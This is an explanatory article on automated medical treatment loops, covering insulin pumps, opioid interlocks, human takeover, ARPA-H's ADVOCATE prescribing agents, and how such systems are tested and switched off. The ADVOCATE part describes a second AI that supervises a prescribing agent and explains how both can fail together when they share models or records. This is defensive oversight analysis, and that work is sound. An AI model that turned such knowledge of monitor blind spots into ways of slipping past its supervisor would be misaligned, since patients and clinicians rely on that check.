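The most mature closed loops treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and a small pump infuses insulin. The target is the desired glucose level, say 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A control rule turns the gap between measurement and target into a dose. A simple version is

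dose = (predicted glucose − target) / (fall in glucose per unit of insulin) − insulin still active

If the software predicts a glucose level of 210, which is 100 above the target, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50, correcting the difference takes 100 / 50 = 2 units. Half a unit from an earlier dose is still active, so the pump should give 1.5 units.

The last term is needed because insulin infused under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. Without it, the prediction would be much the same five minutes later and the pump would give another 2 units. After half an hour the pump would have given six doses, or 12 units, enough to lower glucose by 600 in a patient who started near 200. Any loop whose treatment acts slowly can overdose a patient in this way.

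A dose limit caps the harm that a wrong reading or a bad calculation can do. The bot also needs a fallback suited to the drug for when it has no usable measurement. Stopping an opioid is usually safe. Going without insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so an insulin pump should return to a preset rate. A drug used to keep up blood pressure in a patient in shock can wear off within minutes, so its pump should continue at the last safe rate and alert staff.

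### Automated insulin delivery

Control-IQ, a system from the American company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes. If it predicts a level below 70, it stops the flow. If it predicts a level above 180, it can add an extra dose of 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour. In the example above, that would be 0.9 units instead of 1.5. The caution makes sense because low glucose can cause a seizure within the hour, while high glucose usually does its damage over years.

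Other systems use different control rules. Medtronic's pumps use a method from industrial control that adds up three terms:

insulin rate = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (accumulated *e*) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

Here *e* is the gap between glucose and the target, and the constants *K* set how strongly the pump responds to the gap's size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is growing. Medtronic's software also subtracts an estimate of the insulin still active. CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 use model predictive control, which tests possible sequences of doses on a mathematical model of the patient. The software picks the sequence that keeps predicted glucose closest to the target, gives only the first dose, and repeats the calculation minutes later with a new reading.

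In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without the automatic loop. The time spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with the loop and remained at 59% without it. The adjusted difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose. Six months is too short to show a reduction in blindness or kidney failure, but earlier research has firmly linked better glucose control to fewer such complications.

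Patients still have plenty to do. Food raises glucose faster than infused insulin lowers it, so a Control-IQ user has to estimate the carbohydrates in each meal and request a dose before eating. Users also replace the infusion tubing every few days, change sensors, charge the pump, tell the system before they exercise and respond to alarms. The iLet pump requires less input, since users only describe a meal as usual, larger or smaller. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) tested the iLet in a 13-week trial of 326 people. A blood measure of average glucose fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among iLet users and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group.

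These systems also fail in well-known ways. If the tubing kinks or slips out, glucose rises and the control rule increases the insulin dose, but the insulin doesn't reach the patient. The software may count the undelivered insulin as active and withhold further doses. The single case of ketoacidosis in the Control-IQ trial followed such a failure. False sensor readings, as in Abbott's recall, can cause the loop to give too much or too little insulin.

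Some failures start outside the loop. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, so pumps could shut down with little warning, and the FDA listed 224 reported injuries. Insulet corrected an Omnipod 5 phone app that dropped a decimal point typed as the first character, so a dose of .15 units became 15. A sensible dose limit would block some errors of this kind, but many adults take 15 units for a large meal, so their limits would not block this one.

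### Stopping an opioid pump when breathing fails

After surgery, some patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button that makes a pump deliver a small dose of an opioid, such as morphine. Pressing the button again has no effect for several minutes. Opioids slow breathing, but a patient who is getting too much usually falls asleep and stops pressing. This protection fails if a relative presses the button, if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, or if the pump also runs a continuous background dose.

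A safety interlock adds a pulse oximeter, and often a sensor for breathing, and stops the pump when the readings become dangerous. It is simpler than an insulin loop because it never increases a dose. It works only if it acts early enough:

sensor delay + decision time + transmission + continuing drug effect < time to injury

All these times start when breathing becomes inadequate. The continuing drug effect is the delay between stopping the pump and the recovery of breathing. It occurs because opioid already in the blood keeps moving into the brain. The figures below are illustrative and given in seconds.

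| | Faster-acting opioid | Slower-acting opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor delay | 60 | 60 |
| Decision time | 30 | 30 |
| Transmission and stopping the pump | 5 | 5 |
| Continuing drug effect | 300 | 900 |
| Total | 395 | 995 |
| Time to injury | 600 | 600 |

With the faster drug, the interlock has 205 seconds to spare. With the slower one, it stops the pump after 95 seconds and the patient still comes to harm. A faster network would save a few seconds at most. The designers would do better to set the limit so that the pump stops while breathing is slow but still adequate. If the pump stops eight minutes earlier, the time to injury grows to 1,080 seconds, which is just enough for the total of 995 seconds. Smaller doses also help, and a nurse can give naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids, but then the patient's safety depends on how fast the nurse arrives.

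Extra oxygen can keep an oximeter reading high while carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, so the reading may not fall until breathing has nearly stopped. For a patient on oxygen, a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath gives an earlier warning.

Suppose the oximeter clip falls off. If the interlock treats a missing signal as normal, the patient has no protection. If it stops the pump at once, she may wake in severe pain because a small movement dislodged the clip, and after a few such nights the staff will look for a way to switch the interlock off. The time budget shows how long the pump can wait. In the worst case, breathing fails just as the clip falls off. The pump then has to stop within 600 − 300 − 5 = 295 seconds with the faster drug, or 1,080 − 900 − 5 = 175 seconds with the slower drug and the earlier limit.

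When a patient's sensor clip comes off, the system should sound a bedside alarm and refuse new button presses. If the clip is still off after two minutes, it should stop any background dose and page a nurse. When the clip goes back on, the pump should stay off until the nurse has checked the patient, because a good reading after a gap doesn't show what happened during it.

Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2014) examined such an interlock in *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*. They first ran a detailed simulation of the system, including how the drug moves through the body and slows breathing, to find how quickly a patient could get into danger. They then built a simpler model of the pump, oximeter, network and controller as a set of states with clocks, and used model checking, in which software explores every possible sequence of states in the model. This covers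 combinations of delays that even a thousand simulated nights might miss. They also showed that the simpler model's timing was cautious enough for its result to apply to the detailed model.

They also designed the system to stay safe when the network fails. It is safer for the controller to keep sending the pump permission to run for a limited time than to rely on a "stop" command, which could get lost. If the connection fails, the pump stops by itself when its last permission expires.

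A correct model can still lead to faulty software. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, BaekGyu Kim, Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues (2011) worked with FDA scientists to reduce this risk. They checked a model of an opioid pump against safety requirements, generated code from the model automatically, and tested the code on a real pump.

These proofs are the strongest assurance anyone has for a monitoring bot, but they cover only what is in the model. If a patient's breathing fails faster than the model allows, or the oximeter reads 95% when the true level is 85%, the pump can run too long even if the proof is correct. The proofs also don't show that nurses would tolerate the interlock. Khanna, Bergese and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression on Inpatient Wards Using Continuous Capnography and Oximetry*, monitored 1,335 patients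 on opioids and detected at least one episode of depressed breathing in 46%. An interlock that stopped the pump at every episode would interrupt pain relief for nearly half of such patients, most of whom would probably have recovered without it.

### Supervising a loop that runs too fast to approve

An insulin loop that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If a supervisor took 30 seconds to approve each one, this would take 2.4 hours per patient per day, spread across the day and night. The opioid interlock cannot wait for approval, because a four-minute delay by the supervisor would use up the whole margin.

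The supervisor therefore works before and after the individual dose. A doctor sets the target, the maximum dose and the conditions under which the loop must switch itself off. While the loop runs, somebody looks for signs of a fault, such as insulin doses that keep rising while glucose doesn't fall, which suggests a blocked tube. When the loop can't continue, a person has to take over.

Taking over from the bot is the hardest of these jobs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a task and leave people the parts they could not automate, while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them. Loops tend to switch themselves off when readings stop making sense, which is also when a newcomer finds the situation hardest to understand.

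The best-known example is from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots put it into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

People also vary widely in how quickly they can take over from an automated system. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. A design that allowed only enough time for the average driver would fail the slower ones, and a patient with an insulin pump could take even longer if asleep.

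A good fallback makes the handover less urgent. If the insulin pump returns to its preset flow, the patient has an hour or more to wake up and work out what has happened. To help her decide what to do, the alarm should also show the last reliable reading, the recent doses, how much drug is still active and which part has failed. A nurse who takes over an opioid pump without knowing that the patient received a dose ten minutes earlier could easily give another. Someone who has not run the treatment by hand for a year needs practice before the loop fails.

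### ADVOCATE, an agent that adjusts heart drugs

Insulin loops and pump interlocks each work with one drug and a few measurements. In January 2026 ARPA-H, the US government agency that funds ambitious health research, announced ADVOCATE, a programme with a much wider scope. It aims to produce a language-model agent that talks to heart-failure patients around the clock, reads their records and home measurements, and writes and changes prescriptions. A second agent is meant to supervise the first. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist managing the programme, said the agent should handle the tasks a cardiologist could do over the phone.

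In September, ARPA-H named the teams and put the cost of the programme at $62.7 million. Three companies are building patient-facing agents. In Atman Health's agent (2026), a language model talks to patients and interprets records, but a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the treatment decisions and always gives the same answer for the same case. UpDoc also separates conversation from decision-making by checking every proposed action against rules that clinicians wrote. Tempus is adding continuous monitoring to its existing patient app and describes the result as a "fully autonomous member of the clinical team".

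UpDoc has the closest thing to a track record. It already has FDA clearance for software that adjusts insulin doses, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (2023), co-written by UpDoc's co-founder Sharif Vakili, reports that patients who gave their glucose readings to a voice agent reached a suitable insulin dose in a median of 15 days, while most of those receiving usual care had not reached one after eight weeks. But the trial had only 32 patients and involved one drug with a simple dosing rule.

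### The case for it and the objections

The argument for ADVOCATE is mainly about access to care. According to Atman Health, 1,454 of the 3,143 American counties have no practising cardiologist. Clinicians treat heart failure with four classes of drug, which they introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values. Atman Health reports that in large patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four.

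*Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies for acute heart failure (STRONG-HF)* (Mebazaa and colleagues, 2022) tested a rapid increase to full doses of heart failure drugs, with frequent check-ups, in a trial of 1,078 patients who had just been in hospital. Within six months, 15.2% of those given the rapid increase died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of those given usual care. Results from the German trial TIM-HF2 also suggest that changes in medication were a likely source of its benefit. ADVOCATE therefore aims to automate the part of the response that probably helps patients most, which earlier monitoring bots left to people. Somebody still has to draw blood, though, and a county without a cardiologist may not have a convenient laboratory either.

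Atman Health's co-founder Rahul Deo warns that one wrong adjustment to the same drugs can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, a kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear oversight by doctors "raises serious concerns about patient safety". According to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*, the American College of Cardiology wrote in reply to a government consultation on medical AI, which was not specifically about ADVOCATE, that the US health system lacks the infrastructure for autonomous AI. The college wants clinicians to remain responsible and to use AI as a tool.

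Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that some federal health officials think such projects are moving too fast on too little evidence, and worry about the influence of Silicon Valley investors. One such investor, Khosla Ventures, backs Atman Health.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a clinician should approve each treatment change. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited bids, states that the overarching goal of the supervisory agent is to end the requirement for this approval. The *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* for bidders states that "more automation is preferred".

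An insulin pump has to act too quickly for a person to approve each dose, but that reason doesn't apply to agents that prescribe medication. Doctors in the German trial changed each patient's medication about five times a year. For 1,000 patients that is 5,000 changes, and approving them at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or roughly a quarter of one clinician's working year. Patients starting from low doses would need more changes, and a careful check may take longer than five minutes. Even so, a clinic could keep a person approving prescriptions while the agent handled phone calls, reminders and the collection of readings. A stronger argument for removing the approval step is that clinicians may approve nearly everything anyway, but nobody has yet tested that with these agents.

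In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework would let an agent's authority grow or shrink with the evidence about its performance. An agent could therefore start by prescribing with a clinician's approval and eventually work alone, once it has shown that its prescriptions are safe.

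### Tests and timetable

ADVOCATE is at an early stage, and ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page lists the teams but no results. The January plan was for 39 months. The companies have 12 months to build prototypes, with tests on simulated patients from the ninth month, and another 12 to prepare them for use. In the last 15 months, which would begin in autumn 2028 counting from September 2026, large randomized studies would compare them with usual care. ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two stages, and expects the patient-facing teams to apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months.

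ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to independently assess the technical performance of the companies' agents and patient outcomes. Kaiser Permanente and a group led by Duke University will test the agents in their health systems. Manesh Patel, the technical lead at Duke, says in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof".

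Kaiser Permanente plans to start with existing records and then use the agents under a cardiologist's oversight. Its randomized trial would enrol about 2,500 patients, and half of them and their doctors would get the agent's help in choosing treatment. If doctors make the final decisions in that trial, a good result would show that the agent is a useful adviser, but not that it can safely prescribe alone.

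The January plan also required a patient-facing agent to keep its serious error rate below 5% after the first year and below 3% after the second, and to do no worse than cardiologists in diagnosis and treatment. If the 3% applied to each medication change, an agent just under the limit could make nearly 150 serious errors a year among the 1,000 patients above. Doctors also make serious errors and often leave patients on doses that are too low, so this may or may not be worse than human care, but it is too many errors to accept without another check.

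### A second AI as supervisor

The supervisory agent is supposed to provide that check. Under the January plan, it receives the patient's messages and the first agent's output, and assesses the risks of acting and of not acting. It then either lets an action go ahead or sends it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning gets worse, it can stop that agent and switch it to a safe mode. Unlike a nurse who receives only alerts, it could therefore detect when the first agent should have raised an alarm and didn't. Warraich considers it the harder of the two systems to build.

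If the supervisor catches 90% of the 150 serious errors, and its failures are independent of the first agent's, 15 errors a year reach patients. Now suppose half the errors come from something that misleads both systems, such as an outdated drug list in the record, and the supervisor catches only 10% of those. It still catches about 68 of the other 75 errors but only about 8 of the shared ones, so about 75 errors a year reach patients, five times as many.

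The supervisor will also stop some good changes. If it wrongly holds 10% of the 4,850 good ones, clinicians will receive 485 false holds along with the 135 real errors caught in the better case. Reviewing these 620 changes is much less work than reviewing all 5,000, but only about one hold in five is justified, and a doctor who notices this may start approving held changes without checking them carefully.

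Systems built separately can still fail in the same situations. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Language models have a similar problem. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

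ARPA-H sensibly required anyone who bid for both the patient-facing agent and the supervisor to submit technically independent proposals. It chose Stanford University, which is not building a patient-facing agent, to build the supervisor. But separate teams can still build on the same language model, since ARPA-H ruled out training new ones from scratch. Their agents will also learn from the same hospitals' records and share any errors in them.

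A supervisor adds most when it uses a different method or different information. Stanford's design has three stages: a filter for unusual outputs, a set of rules, and a language-model agent that investigates and gives reasons for each claim. The rules are likely to fail on different cases from the language model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tested rules and a panel of language models on planted errors, with encouraging results. Together they missed 3% of the errors, compared with about 4% (0.29 × 0.13) if they had failed independently. Real errors may be harder for both to catch than planted ones.

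Information from outside the record would help the supervising agent catch errors that start there. It could ask the patient to read out the label on her pill bottle, or wait for a new potassium result before allowing a higher dose. It should also form its own view before it sees the first agent's explanation, for the same reason that an auditor should not see a bot's ratings. The Applied Physics Laboratory could measure how independent the two agents are by planting errors in the records they both read as well as in the first agent's output. If the supervisor catches 90% of bad outputs but few bad records, prescriptions should still require a clinician's approval.

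## How safety is argued and tested

A developer who wants a clinic to use a monitoring bot has to show that patients will be safe. To do this, the developer writes a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A good score on old readings is only part of that argument. The developer starts the safety case by looking for ways the service could harm someone.

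### Hazards along the care pathway

In a hazard analysis, engineers and clinicians search methodically for ways a system could contribute to harm. If they examine only the software, they will look for wrong ratings and crashes, but following a reading from the scale to the change in treatment may also show them that nobody answers alerts on public holidays. The Philips heart alerts were lost after the algorithm had flagged the events, so that hazard was elsewhere in the pathway from reading to treatment.

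The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a study of drug infusions in intensive care, which used four scenarios with different levels of automation and autonomy. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) report the study's 26 interviews in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They interviewed four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators.

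The interviews used three versions of a case from the paper, in which a fictional 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis needs insulin. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programmes the pump and adjusts it. In the automated version, barcodes replace the manual checks and the pump programmes itself. In the autonomous version, the pump also chooses a treatment protocol and changes the insulin rate within preset limits as glucose changes.

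Staff raised problems that a test of the pump alone would not reveal. One nurse explained that nurses adjust pumps while they assess the patient, so automation "would probably only free up seconds". A hospital that expected larger savings might cut staff, and nurses would then see patients less often. Another staff member asked how far a pump should raise the insulin before it detects that something else is wrong. The interviews in 2019 were about a hypothetical device, so they can't show how often such problems would occur, but they suggest what to test.

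### What three methods find and miss

The SAM project also analysed infusions with three methods. The table shows the kind of problem each tends to find, with examples from the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* and invented equivalents for home monitoring.

| Method | What it examines | Infusion example | Home-monitoring equivalent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
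| FRAM | How everyday work varies, and why | Doctors rarely write complete prescriptions | Nurses phone patients who sounded unwell last time, without an alert | Rare, serious failures |
| SHERPA | How people could get each step of a task wrong | A nurse puts a label on the wrong syringe | A nurse phones the wrong patient about an alert | Technical faults, such as a network failure |
| SMART | Barriers that prevent a hazard or limit its harm | The pump wrongly assumes it may depart from guidelines | The bot assumes a nurse is on duty when nobody is | Trade-offs in daily work and the psychology of errors |

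In their FRAM analysis, *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) divided the work into 38 functions. They found that nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has written a prescription, for example when a patient needs it urgently and the doctor is busy treating them. A pump that refused to start without an electronic prescription would enforce the official rule but delay urgent treatment. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) suggest a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the order.

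Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary errors such as picking up the wrong syringe, which SHERPA is designed to find. Nobody has measured which method finds the most hazards. The University of York considers a clean comparison impossible, partly because an analyst who applies a second method to the same ward has already learned from the first. According to the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, the people involved also affect the result, because an analyst depends on staff to explain how the work is really done.

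It is therefore sensible to combine methods and include people who do the work. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, did both for a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. They mapped the procedure with clinicians, then used SHARD to examine what happens if information is missing, late or wrong, and STPA to find control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. A team assessing a home-monitoring bot could use SHARD to consider a weight reading that arrives six hours late, and STPA to consider an "all clear" message sent while a second reading is pending.

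### A safety case for a home-monitoring bot

Suppose a clinic wants a bot to sort daily weight, blood pressure and oxygen readings from adults with heart failure, with nurses on duty day and night to answer alerts. The top claim of its safety case could be that these patients are at no greater risk than they were when nurses looked at every reading. Three claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
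|---|---|
| The readings are accurate enough to act on. | Home devices checked against clinic measurements, including oximeters on dark skin |
| The bot flags nearly every reading that needs attention within a day. | Tests on the clinic's own readings, then regular audits of readings it did not flag |
| Patients with flagged readings get suitable care in time. | Response times, simulated emergencies and records of what nurses and doctors did |

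This argument would fail even with perfect evidence in every row, because a patient who is getting worse may stop sending readings. There is then no reading to measure accurately, flag or follow up, so all three claims can be true while she lies ill at home. This problem is easy to overlook because tests of a bot usually start with the readings that arrived.

The clinic could repair the argument with a fourth claim, that staff notice when a patient stops sending readings and check on her soon enough for her level of risk. Volunteers could test this by stopping their readings without warning the nurses. If the clinic can't support the claim, it should limit the bot to patients who live with someone able to call for help, or not use it.

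### "A clinician reviews the output"

A developer with weak evidence for the second claim may add that a clinician reviews the bot's output. This review protects patients from the bot's errors only if the clinician sees the cases it gets wrong, has time to examine them, recognises the errors and has the power to correct them. If she sees only alerts, she doesn't see the cases the bot missed.

Evidence that the bot and the clinician each perform well doesn't show that they work well together. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a Danish study of software that helps emergency call operators recognise cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who used it did not improve significantly. They may have lost confidence in the software because of too many false alarms, or they may already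 have been too good to improve much. The study did not investigate the cause.

A clinic should test its nurses by planting wrong recommendations in the bot's output, and put the share they catch in the safety case. If they catch 60%, the clinic can't assume that their review removes every error. It also has to repeat the test once nurses are used to the bot, because they may come to rely on it. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers trained on an automated car's limits still came to rely on it within a week, and spent most of their time reading or on their phones.

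### Four stages of testing

The developer can collect this evidence in stages, from tests that affect nobody's care to a trial that compares patients' outcomes:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Whether ratings match clinicians' judgements or recorded outcomes | How the bot copes with live data, or how staff respond |
| Silent running | The real alert rate, delays, missing data and failed runs | What nurses do with alerts |
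| Supervised use | Response times, overruled alerts and workload | Whether patients would have done as well without the bot |
| Randomized trial | The effect of the whole service on patients | Very rare failures, or the effect of a later version |

Kim and colleagues' tests of Sentinel belong to the first stage, although their paper describes the agent as already deployed in patient care. The next stage is silent running. *STEP (2026)* describes one form of this, in which a frozen version of the software runs on live data in its intended setting and clinicians can't see its predictions. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

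Silent running is also the time to test unusual inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking for delays, missing data, and how often a model is used on patients it was not built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress tests before live use, for example with X-rays distorted by metal implants. For a home-monitoring bot, a tester could enter a weight in pounds as kilograms, or merge two patients' records.

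A silent test creates an ethical problem if the bot recognises an emergency that nobody else has noticed. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment also complicates informed consent. A safety monitor from outside the ordinary staff could see the most serious alerts and step in if nobody has acted within an hour. The test would no longer be completely silent for those patients, but would still measure most of what the clinic needs to know.

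In supervised use, nurses receive the alerts while a clinician still looks at every reading. Starting with a few dozen patients limits the harm if something goes wrong. A randomized trial then compares patients who have the bot with similar patients who don't. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a way to choose a good model before running an expensive randomized trial.

The cost is easy to see in an example. Suppose 8% of patients die within a year, as in the monitored group of the German heart-failure trial TIM-HF2. A clinic wants to show that replacing nurses' routine review with a bot raises this by no more than 2 percentage points. The number of patients in each group is about

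*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the death rate and *d* is the largest acceptable increase. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of success if the bot is just as safe, and a 2.5% chance of passing one that raises deaths by the full 2 points. With *p* = 0.08 and *d* = 0.02, the trial needs about 2,900 patients in each group, followed for a year.

According to *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI medical devices. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* examined 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found that almost none tested semi-autonomous or generative systems, the category that includes language-model agents.

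### How many emergencies a test needs

Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, or 95.8%. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% range of roughly 80% to 99% for the share of emergencies Sentinel would catch in the long run. A bot that missed one emergency in five on average would still catch at least 23 of 24 about 3% of the time. Even catching all 24 could not rule out a miss rate of 10%.

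Showing that a bot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes a much larger test. If the true miss rate is *m* and errors are independent, the chance of catching all *n* emergencies is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a bot that misses 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

The bot has to catch all 299 emergencies. In the Sentinel study, 24 of 467 readings were emergencies, so a sample with the same mix would need about 5,800 labelled readings (299 × 467 / 24) to include that many. The clinicians would have to rate about 400 more to replace the readings they could not agree on.

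The test is affordable, since three clinicians who each spent 15 seconds per reading would need about 78 hours in total, and running Sentinel would cost about $2,100. But ratings made that quickly are not accurate enough to measure a 1% miss rate. If 5% of the 299 readings that the panel called emergencies were not emergencies, a bot that rated every reading correctly would appear to miss about 15 emergencies. Clinicians would need to review each apparent emergency more carefully, ideally with information about what happened to the patient afterwards.

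A test that allows no misses also rejects many good bots. A bot with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would catch all 299 emergencies only 22% of the time. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer but raises the requirement to 473 emergencies, or about 9,200 readings.

The calculation also assumes that each emergency is a fresh test. Kim and colleagues drew their 500 readings from 340 patients on a single weekday, so some patients counted more than once. If a bot understands one patient's record correctly, it will probably handle her next reading correctly too. When each patient contributes *k* emergencies and results for the same patient have a correlation of *r*, the sample is worth roughly

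*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent emergencies. For 299 emergencies from 60 patients, *k* is about 5. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 100, and a perfect score would then rule out a miss rate above 3%, not 1%. A clinic should therefore collect readings from many patients over several months instead of following the same people for two weeks.

### Testing by patient group

A high average can hide poor performance in one group. In the Sentinel study, 24% of patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease that can make low oxygen normal for them. If they had six of the 24 emergencies, a bot that caught all six could still have a true miss rate of up to 39%, by the same formula. To rule out a 5% miss rate, the bot would have to catch 59 out of 59 emergencies in each group.

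A clinic can't test every combination of age, sex and illness, so it should choose groups in which it has reason to expect problems. It can also collect extra emergency cases from those groups, as long as it leaves them out of its estimate of the overall alert rate. For a home-monitoring bot, the groups should include people with dark skin, people with COPD and people whose medical records contain little because they rarely see a doctor. Kim and colleagues published their patients' ages, sexes and illnesses, but their table of patient characteristics doesn't include race or skin colour.

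More data alone will not reveal a fault that also affects the reference standard. Suppose a pulse oximeter shows 94% for a dark-skinned patient whose true level is 87%. The clinicians who label the reading see 94% and call it harmless. The bot also classifies it as harmless, and the test counts its answer as correct. To find the error, the clinic needs blood samples or a record of what happened to the patient.

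### When the bot changes

Change control means that nobody may alter a working system until the new version has passed agreed tests and a named person has approved it. For a monitoring bot, this covers the language model, its instructions, its tools and the alert limits. A new brand of scale or electronic record system also needs a test, because it changes the data the bot receives.

Some participants in the SAM interviews suggested locking the algorithm. Developers could train a separate copy on new data and release it after testing. Sujan and colleagues warn that locking may not suit a system that has to respond quickly to a fault or a new situation. A clinic also can't lock a model that the provider may replace without notice, so its contract should guarantee access to a fixed version.

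The published set of 500 readings is too small to be the basis for approving an update to Sentinel. A new version that missed 10% of emergencies would still have a 29% chance of catching at least 23 of the 24 in the set. The set also becomes less useful each time developers adjust the bot to do better on it, so they need new readings that they have not used for development.

The clinic can save labelling time by running the old and new versions of Sentinel on the same new readings and asking clinicians to judge only those on which the versions disagree. Two runs of the same version disagree on about 8% of readings, so clinicians would see about 800 disagreements in 10,000 readings even if nothing had changed. The clinic can measure this background rate by running the old version twice, and a higher rate between versions suggests a real difference. This method can't find errors that both versions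 make, so clinicians should also label a random sample of the readings on which the versions agree.

### When to switch it off

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after its development, with little direct evidence from systems in live use. They conclude that monitoring is more useful when people have decided in advance what to do about a problem. For a clinic that receives 1,000 readings a day and checks a random 33 of the unflagged ones, the rules might be:

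| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| The daily simulated emergency doesn't reach a nurse in time | Nurses read all incoming readings until the route works |
| An untested version of the model is running | Go back to the last approved version, or to fixed rules |
| The week's sample of unflagged readings contains 17 or more misses | Use fixed rules and let the bot run silently |
| A patient comes to serious harm after the bot rated a reading harmless | A named doctor decides the same day whether to stop the bot |

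At the Sentinel study's miss rate, a week's sample would contain about nine misses, and chance alone would bring the count to the limit of 17 about once in three years. If the miss rate doubled, the count would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching the limit each week. A lower limit would detect the increase sooner but would more often switch off a bot that was working properly.

The daily number of alerts gives a quicker but less specific warning. At Sentinel's higher alert rate, a clinic would expect about 332 alerts from 1,000 readings, and the count would nearly always fall between 287 and 377 by chance alone. Staff should look for the cause of any count outside that range, but such a count doesn't justify switching the bot off. Low counts matter too, because they may mean that readings or alerts are getting lost.

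Switching the bot off can also harm patients if nobody is ready to do its work. The fixed rules from the Sentinel study would need 38 more staff-hours a day than the agent at its higher alert rate. A clinic that can't spare those hours may keep using a faulty bot because the backup is worse. Such a clinic needs an agreement with another centre, or a safe way to put off routine calls, before it relies on the bot.

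The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* recommends written procedures for handing work back to people, with simulations and practice runs in the workplace. Sujan and colleagues divide handover design into when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on, and how. When a home-monitoring bot hands over, the nurse in charge would need a list of all patients with readings still waiting for review, the most worrying first, and the recent readings that the bot had rated harmless.

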